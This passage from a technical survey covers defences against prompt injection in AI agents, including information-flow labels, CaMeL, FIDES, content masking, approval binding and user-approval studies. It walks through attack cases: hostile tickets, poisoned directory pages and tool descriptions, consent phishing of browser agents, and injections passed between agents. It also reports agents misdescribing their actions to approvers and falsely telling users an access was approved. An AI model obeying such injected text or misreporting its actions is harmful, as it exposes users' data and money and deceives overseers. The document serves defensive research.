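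The usual reply is that the model writes the permission from the user's words before it can see any outside content. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents in a system called CapScope. A model predicts what access the task will need before it can see the code repository or any tool output. CapScope turns the prediction into a fixed limit on access for the whole task. If the agent later reads hostile text and requests too much access for a sub-agent, the sub-agent still can't exceed that limit.

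This answers the objection for ticket 4711, because the customer can't influence a permission that is complete before anyone opens his ticket. The answer is weaker for MiniScope, where an agent may revise its plan after reading the ticket and the user has to catch any unwanted addition.

The reply also assumes that the model's input contains nothing an attacker wrote, which could be wrong. A user may paste part of a web page into her request, which is why Zhu and colleagues don't trust the full text of a prompt. Conseca's trusted context can include file names, which an outsider might choose when sending an attachment. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain instructions.

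PAuth has a similar weak point. Sharma and colleagues say that no one can inject instructions into a server's model because it has no access to outside data. But the model receives the tool schemas of every other connected server. If these include written descriptions, as MCP's usually do, a hostile server could put instructions in its own description to try to influence the rules that the bank's model writes. PAuth's restricted form of Python would limit what that model could write, but it wouldn't stop the model from writing a wrong account number. Each server could reduce this risk by using only reviewed schemas.

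### Tasks that leave the choice to the content

Some instructions don't contain enough information to derive an exact permission, however well the model interprets them. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but not which records the agent may change, whom it may contact or when it should stop. An instruction to carry out the request in a ticket even lets the customer choose the operation.

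A permission derived in advance depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information:

permitted calls = g(instruction, trusted information)

If the worker writes "do what this ticket asks", the permission derived from this instruction must be the same whether the ticket is for the $12 that the company owes or $900 for an attacker. A permission broad enough for every honest request will also allow some dishonest ones.

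In Conseca's test, the policy blocked the planted request to forward emails in every task except one. In that task, the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, so forwarding was arguably what the user had asked for. Tsai and Bagdasarian regard this as a fundamental limitation. They mention asking the user for more context, or cleaning up tool results before the policy model sees them, as possible remedies.

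PAuth requires the user's approval whenever a call depends on content that it can't interpret exactly. This is safer but much less convenient. AgentDojo includes tasks that point to instructions elsewhere because it was designed to study injection, so the 29 original tasks that needed approval don't show how common open-ended requests are in practice.

Limiting an agent's resources can still help when its actions are unrestricted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes task scoping, which specifies the actions an agent may take, from resource scoping. Confining the agent to one customer's records, as OBPE can, is resource scoping. It would protect other customers' data even if the worker let the agent follow any instruction in the ticket, but the agent might still pay a refund the customer isn't owed.

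Deployers can also replace some open-ended instructions with rules. "Refund the delivery charge if the courier's record shows a late delivery" covers many tickets and gives PAuth an exact condition to check. This rule doesn't cover a parcel that arrives on time but broken, so the company has to write another rule or the agent has to ask the worker.

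## Tracking which content influenced a call

A server can't derive an exact limit in advance from an instruction such as "do what this ticket asks", but the runtime can still track which parts of a proposed call came from the ticket. A card number that the customer typed looks just like one from the company's order records, and only its origin shows that the agent shouldn't send $900 to that card. Surapani and colleagues want every call checked against both a record of these origins and the agent's authority.

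### Labels and the check before a call

In information-flow control, the runtime attaches a provenance label to each value to record which sources it came from. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. The paper's labels have two parts. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the value. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value.

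A computed value takes the most restrictive label of its inputs:

integrity = trusted if every input is trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers = readers of input 1 ∩ readers of input 2 ∩ …

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Costa and colleagues count everything in a language model's context as an input to the text it writes, because they have no precise way to tell which parts the model used.

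Before a consequential call, such as sending an email or a payment, ordinary code makes two checks:

1. The choice of tool and all the arguments must be trusted.
2. Everyone who will receive the data must be among its readers.

A deployer can relax the first check for some arguments. For example, they might require an email's recipient to be trusted but allow its text to quote an outsider.

Suppose the support worker asks her agent to email the March returns report to the courier, whose address is in an online trade directory. Anyone can edit the directory, and an attacker has replaced the courier's address with his own.

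| Value | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The directory page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The address from the page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The March returns report | Trusted | Company staff |

The agent proposes to send the report to the address from the page. The first check fails because the recipient is untrusted, and the second fails because the address doesn't belong to a member of staff. If the attachment were a public price list, only the first check would stop the email. If the address came from the company's own contact list, the first check would pass, but the second would still fail unless somebody added the courier to the report's readers.

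The decision to send the email also has a label. If the model read the directory page before it proposed the call, the page may have prompted the call, so the call is untrusted even if the address came from the contact list. If an agent reads everything into one context, any untrusted text makes all its later calls untrusted, and it will soon be unable to do anything consequential. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, avoid this by keeping most untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

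### CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name, such as "$email-summary-1", without seeing them.

This design still let an attacker change a value. If he misled the quarantined model into returning the wrong email address, the privileged model would send a document there. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, and presented CaMeL as a solution. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

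1. The planner, a privileged model, sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't give their holder a right to use anything.
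4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy. If they don't satisfy it, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

For the returns report, the program might look like this:

```
page = read_page("trade-directory.example/courier")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the courier's email address", page, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=march_report)
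```

An instruction on the page to export the customer list has no effect, because the program has no such step and the planner never reads the page. The attacker can still get his own address into the variable `address`, but the interpreter then finds that it came from the page and doesn't send the email without the worker's approval.

For ticket 4711, the planner could write a program that looks up the courier's record, refunds $12 to the original card if the parcel was late, and has the quarantined model draft a reply. Attack A fails because the program doesn't export anything, and attack B fails because the program fixes the amount and the card. Attack C fails if the program relies on the courier's record rather than the ticket. In attack D, the other customer's address has a label that excludes the customer who wrote the ticket, so the interpreter blocks the reply. OBPE's response filtering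 would keep that address out of the agent's context, whereas labels let the agent use it for other purposes.

### FIDES

CaMeL's planner must write its program before it sees any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. FIDES maintains a label for the whole conversation and hides only data that would make this label more restrictive.

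Suppose a tool returns three emails with trusted dates and untrusted text. FIDES shows the model the dates but stores each email's text in a variable and shows only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also inspect the text directly, but this makes the conversation untrusted, and policy may then block later calls.

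FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answers to a certain type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. One bit can't contain an instruction to forward the inbox, so a deployer may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer to "Does any of these emails ask for a meeting?" even though the emails are untrusted.

Sharma and colleagues classify both systems, like Progent, as access control, although CaMeL's program comes from the user's request. Both systems keep their labels within one runtime, whereas PAuth uses signed envelopes to carry a value's origin between servers.

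### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers have most often used to compare these systems, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Its 97 ordinary tasks include making payments and reservations. Researchers pair these tasks with attackers' goals and plant injections aimed at those goals in the data the agent reads. Code then checks the final state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Studies have used versions with 629 or 949 pairs of task and attack.

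Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL at first completed 67% of the tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives a later figure of 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL's original evaluation counted two attacks as successful. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as a successful attack.

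Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases they found harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
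| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped every attack in both designs, and FIDES's variables recovered some of the lost tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. However, the labelling favoured the security result, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real deployer doesn't know where attacks will appear, so they may miss a field, or mark too many and lose more tasks.

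Other researchers have had less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version, which blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. Differences in models, policies and adaptations probably explain much of the gap between these results and the original 77%, so none of these figures is a good guide to a particular deployment.

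Garby and colleagues also showed that many of these attacks barely test the labels. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that a program for the user's task would not normally use, so planning first is usually enough to stop it. Even without policy checks, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 let only one of 240 completed attacks succeed. The checks reduced this to zero but blocked almost half of the useful work. Attacks aimed at values instead of tools would test the labels better.

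Newer models make the benchmark even less informative. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran all 949 attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every one without a defence, though they caution that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general immunity. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, they found that stronger models also cope better with CaMeL's restrictions. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies on data, so these losses come from planning first.

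### Numbers and choices in place of text

Type-directed privilege separation develops the idea of restricted answers further. The privileged agent may receive only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* tests this on three agents:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
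|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Some decisions need little information. For the shopping agent, a quarantined model converts each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews. The scheduling agent needs only a list of time slots. Bug reports lose much more information when converted, because the details that help a programmer are often in the prose.

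### Masking parts of a web page

A browser agent has to look at a page to decide what to click, and the page may mix the site's own buttons with strangers' comments. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the untrusted parts with placeholders such as "user comment", so that the agent still sees the layout and buttons. If the agent needs information from a comment, it asks a quarantined model, which can return only a number, a date, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a list.

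On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no injections succeeded. The method relies on an honest site owner who labels every untrusted part of the page correctly. Labelling may not take much work, since 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. For unlabelled sites, a model can infer the labels from the page's structure without reading the untrusted text, but then the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

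Masking protects the agent from instructions but doesn't track private data. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, add labels that specify who may read each piece of content. A shop's page might contain a public price, an untrusted review and a saved card number that only the user and the shop may see. SPIDES hides the review and the card number. If the agent reveals the card number to itself, it can then send data only to the shop, unless the user approves an exception. SPIDES also requires approval before any untrusted content can influence a click or form on a site where the user may have an account.

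Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the attacker controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text, including the quarantined one. Under this assumption, no attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 4.6–6.8% succeeded against content masking. SPIDES completed 67.1–86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It requires site owners to label their pages and treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

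### Rules for a whole session

A deployer who can't track individual values can limit which permissions an agent holds together in one session. In June 2025, Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can follow instructions in a stranger's text to find private data and send it out. Millstone and colleagues conclude that a policy must remove one of the three or put a check on it. They add that such an agent can leak data even without an attacker, by carrying a secret from one tool to another.

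Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, covered that November, is broader. An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check, or start a new session with an empty context.

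The helpdesk agent has all three. The lethal trifecta covers attacks A and D, in which private data leaves the company, but not attack B, which moves money without revealing private data. The Rule of Two also covers attack B, because a refund changes something. Under either rule, the deployer would have to put a check on the agent or remove the ticket, the customer records or the ability to reply, all of which the agent needs.

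These rules are easy to apply because a deployer can check them by reading a list of tools. They are also crude, since they treat a $12 refund like a $900 one, and an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage, for instance by defacing a public website after reading a hostile page. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses patterns that make a similar trade-off by deliberately keeping an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

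A new session helps only if it starts without untrusted content. If an agent saves notes from a web page and loads them the next day, it loads the attacker's text too. In *Caging the Agents*, an agent had this problem because its memory linked to an editable "constitution".

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Combining values can only make a label more restrictive, so restrictions tend to spread. If the helpdesk agent reads two customers' records into one context, the readers of anything it then writes are

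{staff, customer 1} ∩ {staff, customer 2} = {staff}

The agent can no longer reply to either customer, even to give a delivery date. In Costa and colleagues' test, spreading such labels lowered the ordinary agent's Slack score from 93.3% to 20.0%.

Hiding values in variables slows the spread but doesn't help when a consequential call needs an untrusted value. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The account number has to come from the website, so a strict policy makes the task impossible.

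The agent RANDORI can use an "endorsement", a statement in the program that a particular untrusted value may count as trusted. The planner writes it before reading any outside data, so an injection can't add one. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks with endorsements and 62.5% without them. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

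Endorsing a value means accepting the risk that the integrity check was meant to prevent. If the planner endorsed the attacker's address from the trade directory, that address would pass the integrity check. The confidentiality check would still stop the returns report, because Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value's integrity doesn't weaken the protection of private data.

### Plans that must depend on untrusted text

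Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of calls solves it whatever the data contain. If S(d) is the set of call sequences that solve the task for data d, this means

S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

for all the data that the agent might meet. "Send my last three emails to Bob" is data-independent, because the agent can forward the emails unread. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" isn't, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

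A CaMeL program can include branches, such as paying a refund only if a delivery was late. Untrusted data can then influence which branch runs but can't add new ones. This offers little protection unless the planner can predict the possibilities. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planner, when told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, wrote a loop that could call whichever tools the file named. Although the program came entirely from the user's request, the file's contents could determine every action. Two attacks succeeded this way with policy checks off.

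The separation can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept this text away from their planners, but one of them included the summary, with the injection in it, in its instruction to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole instruction as its user's request, and the agent sent the email.

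Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, adding the second channel to CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by only a further 3.2 percentage points.

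### False data in a correct plan

Suppose the company has no courier records, so the program for ticket 4711 uses the quarantined model to check whether the customer says his parcel was late. The answer is only one bit, but a false "yes" is enough for attack C to make the program pay the refund. Restricting the size of an answer limits how an attacker can redirect an agent, but it does not limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

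Requiring trusted evidence before any refund would also deny refunds to honest customers whose only evidence is their own word, which is the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

False data can also mislead people. An outsider's email might cause FIDES's quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent would still send to the right person. Costa and colleagues exclude these "text-to-text" attacks from their guarantee. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't check the agent's final output to its user. If a document contains the sentence "Forward this file to finance", the summary may repeat it, and the user may then forward the file herself.

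### What the guarantees cover

Each guarantee below holds only if the labels and policies are correct.

| System | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The agent makes only calls that the planner's program allows, and their arguments satisfy the policy | Which branch runs; false values that the policy accepts; the wording of the final answer |
| FIDES | No call copies private data to someone who may not read it; untrusted text can't cause a consequential call, except through restricted answers the deployer accepts | What an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls; false answers |
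| Type-directed separation | No untrusted text reaches the privileged agent | False numbers and choices |
| Content masking | No untrusted text reaches the browser agent on correctly labelled sites, unless the user approves it | Leaks of private data; false answers |
| SPIDES | Without the user's approval, untrusted content can't influence a consequential action, and private data can't reach an unauthorised site | Mistaken approvals |

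FIDES's guarantee for private data is called explicit secrecy. Take two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their private parts, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of calls. Then:

public part of g(d₁) = public part of g(d₂)

The private data therefore can't change what this sequence makes public, but they may determine which sequence the agent chooses. If the agent sends a reminder only to customers who owe money, anyone who sees that a customer received one can infer the debt, even if the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost every public action once the agent has read something private.

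Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for RANDORI and any other agent written in their language, which is that private data can't affect what an outsider sees except through whether the program finishes. They checked the proof by computer. They developed the language partly because they had found leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as private, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't write such a program, so he would need the planner to produce one by chance or the user to paste his text into her request.

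They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer text. Tallam and Miller add that loops, errors and timing can reveal private data without any forbidden call. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unpaid invoice, the site's owner can learn the number of unpaid invoices by counting the visits.

No proof can establish that the initial labels are right. Costa and colleagues suggest trusting an email's sender address if the mail server has authenticated it, and a deployer might then trust everything a coworker writes. If an attacker takes over the coworker's account, the attacker's emails will carry the same label as the coworker's.

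## User approval, and who really gives it

Several of these designs ask the user when their rules can't decide whether to allow a call. PAuth asks about any payment that no rule permits, and CaMeL may ask before it uses an untrusted address. The user's approval should add a decision that an attacker can't make for her by misleading the model. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for this. An attacker-controlled agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the agent then takes.

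User approval can be compared to the second factor in a login. A one-time code protects an account because someone who steals the password usually doesn't have the code. If the user types both into the same fake page, the code adds no protection. Similarly, approval adds no protection if the agent can press the approval button itself.

### Three places to ask

The authorisation server controls the OAuth consent screen, so the agent's developer can't change what it shows. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that users sign in there with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, a private key kept on the user's device. But the user normally sees this screen when she connects the agent, long before it proposes a particular refund.

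An agent can also pause during a task, once it knows the amount and the card, and ask for confirmation in its own window. However, the helpdesk's server receives the same token whether the worker said yes, no or never saw the question. In the Kiro attack, the editor loaded the new settings whatever the developer answered. The IETF draft therefore does not count confirmation in a local window as authorisation by itself. The agent must tie the confirmation to a grant from the authorisation server, which makes the final decision.

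The draft suggests doing this through a separate device, using a protocol called CIBA. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed it for situations such as a call centre checking a caller's identity or a customer approving a payment at a shop's terminal. With an agent, it would work like this:

1. The runtime sends the authorisation server the scopes it wants and a hint that identifies the user, such as her email address.
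2. The server immediately returns an identifier for the request and contacts her phone.
3. She authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the runtime collects a token from the server, or the server sends it one.

A Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) request may include a "binding message", a short text shown on both devices so that the user can tell they are part of the same transaction. A random code is enough. The client writes the message, which does not limit what the token permits, so a misled agent could write "refund $12" and request a scope that allows any refund. Combining CIBA with a Rich Authorization Request would let the authorisation server, rather than the client, describe the operation.

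Kasselman and colleagues also note that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for confirmation arises mid-task, and that this may require further standards work. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), an individual IETF proposal, describes a token that records confirmed authorisation for one specific operation.

### A browser agent at the consent screen

A consent screen protects an account only if the account holder is the one who presses the button. Hossen tested what happens when a browser agent in the account holder's signed-in session can press it too.

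In one scenario, a user asks the agent to summarise a page about a billing export. An attacker has added a two-sentence note to the page, with a link to a consent screen on another site where a third-party program requests access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note supplies a webhook, an address where the service will send the account's billing events. The user never mentioned the program or the address, and in both cases the access continues after the agent has finished.

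Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on browser-use, an open-source framework. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). In 92 runs where the page had a harmless note instead, no agent sent a request. The agents gave all 53 approvals even though the consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". In ten of these, the screen also included an instruction to review the details before approving.

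Criminals already trick people into approving malicious programs on genuine consent screens, a technique called consent phishing. In Hossen's version, the attacker only has to trick the agent, and no person sees the screen.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 in its prompt that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, compared with ten of ten without the instruction. With so few runs, the true success rate with the instruction could be from about 35% to 93%. On another version of the pages, whose addresses and markup labelled the untrusted parts, only one of ten attacks succeeded with the same instruction. A developer who tested only that version would have thought the instruction worked much better than it did.

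The 73 successes also depended on a direct, clearly visible note. In a smaller test on the labelled pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in four of ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of ten with gpt-5.4.

### The authority envelope gate

Hossen's remedy is to have the service compare each approval with the user's task. An "authority envelope" lists the approvals that the task authorises, and the user's side fixes it before the agent opens any page. For access to an account, the service completes a request only if

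(client, account) ∈ envelope(task)

where ∈ means that the pair is on the list. For a webhook, the list contains addresses. A request for a summary authorises no approvals, so its envelope is empty and the service rejects every one the agent sends.

With this gate in place, the agents still sent the request in all 70 attack runs. Some retried after a rejection, and the service rejected all 103 requests. The agents completed the action in all 73 control runs whose task named it. Hossen also tested a task that named one account while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in five of five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the difference and submitted nothing in eight runs.

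The perfect score shows that the gate works when the envelope is correct. In the tests, the envelope came from a configuration file or from a simple program that recognised two forms of task and returned an empty envelope for anything else. A real system would need to interpret ordinary requests, and its mistakes would block wanted actions or admit unwanted ones. The gate also rejects a legitimate webhook if the user only asks the agent to complete pending tasks, so the user then has to repeat the request with the address. The gate doesn't check the scope against the task, even though an OAuth client chooses its own scope. Hossen says a deployed envelope would have to name the scope too.

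The test server had no login and never asked the user to authenticate before an approval. Many real services also skip this step by reusing an existing session, but one that required a fresh passkey confirmation on the user's phone might have stopped the agent even without a gate. Hossen also left out services that require an administrator's consent.

The service would have to know that an agent is controlling the session, and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both ends and could do this. An outside service would need an agreed way to receive envelopes from its users. For webhooks, a proxy or the agent's browser could make the comparison instead, because the request contains the full address. They couldn't do this for consent, because only the service has the record of which program is asking for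 which account.

The gate also does not protect the agent's report to its user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's summary listed approving the access as a next step. A user who followed this advice would approve the access herself. In two others, the agent reported that access had been approved when the service had refused it. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision to the user directly.

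### How often people approve

Asking a user for approval helps only if the user reads the request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents rely heavily on asking users for approval. Often the only alternative is a model that reviews each call, and users have little control over it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

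Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each call. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Still, the gap is large, and the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

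Suppose that ten hostile tickets out of 10,000 mislead the helpdesk agent, as in the earlier example, and the worker has to approve every refund. If she did as well as these testers, the number of successful attacks would be

10 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 8.6

People did better in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as allowing an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% did. Only 21% allowed a public post about the trip, but 35% let the assistant read private messages, which is more worrying.

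Other participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The rules blocked a smaller share of out-of-task actions than asking about every action did, by about 20 percentage points.

Many users avoid prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

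### Asking less often

One response is to ask only about rare actions that the user can't undo. Anthropic's data give some support for this, because users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may give users more to disagree with, but they evidently read some questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

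The helpdesk, for example, could pay small refunds to the original card automatically and ask the worker only about refunds to a new card. She might then see one question a day instead of a hundred.

However, asking users fewer questions doesn't necessarily make their answers more careful. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the out-of-task actions. The comparison is imperfect because those participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. MCP's step-up requests could have the same problem, since a hostile request may arrive just after several legitimate ones.

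It is also hard to decide which actions can safely skip user approval. Reading a customer's address doesn't change the database, but once the agent has sent that address to a stranger, nobody can take it back. An "always allow" button also reduces the number of approval requests, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that it silently widens what the user trusts.

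A misled agent can also keep asking until its user gives in. The system that Kodathala and colleagues built allows only one pending question per session and blocks an agent after three refusals. Even so, repeated requests succeeded 45–60% of the time against simulated approvers.

Asking the user rarely still seems better if fixed rules limit the damage from actions the user isn't asked to approve. A worker can't examine hundreds of refunds a day but can probably examine one. None of these studies measured how well people judge a question they see only once a day, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

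Auto mode lets a classifier model give most approvals. It returns to manual prompts after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier may well catch more attacks than a tired user would, but its approval is a prediction that the action is acceptable, not a decision by the account holder. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

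### Approving one exact operation

Payment law offers a model for the questions that remain. Under European rules for remote payments, a customer's approval code must be linked to the amount and the payee, and she must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Kodathala and colleagues do the same for agents with a gateway on a separate computer:

1. The gateway turns the agent's proposed call into a standard description that includes the tool and every argument.
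2. It computes a digest, SHA256(description), and writes an approval card from the same description.
3. The user reads the card on her phone and approves it with a passkey, which signs a value tied to the digest.
4. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments, the digest no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

Attack B shows why an approval needs both the digest and the card. Without the digest, the worker might approve a $12 refund and the agent might then send $900. Without the card, the model could describe the $900 refund as "the delivery charge for order 88". The worker would approve that description, and the digest would only ensure that the $900 refund was sent unchanged.

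Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 609 AgentDojo attacks in which the agent lied about what it was doing. The simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when it saw only the agent's description and 3% of the time when it saw the card. But when the approver was one that trusted the agent's explanation whenever one appeared beside the card, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

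Fifteen language models also stood in for human approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

Approving on a phone made no measurable difference compared with approving in a trusted window on the agent's own computer, because the tests never let the attacker control that window. If the attacker did control the window, a phone would help, but the user would still have to trust the page that shows the card, because a passkey doesn't display what it signs.

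Current products often lack this binding. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight where they could measure this. Millstone and colleagues set a similar requirement for OBPE. A held call must wait for approval on a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and approval can only release that call, not override the data owner's policy. Millstone and colleagues did not test how well lasting approvals work.

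*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* provides evidence from people. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
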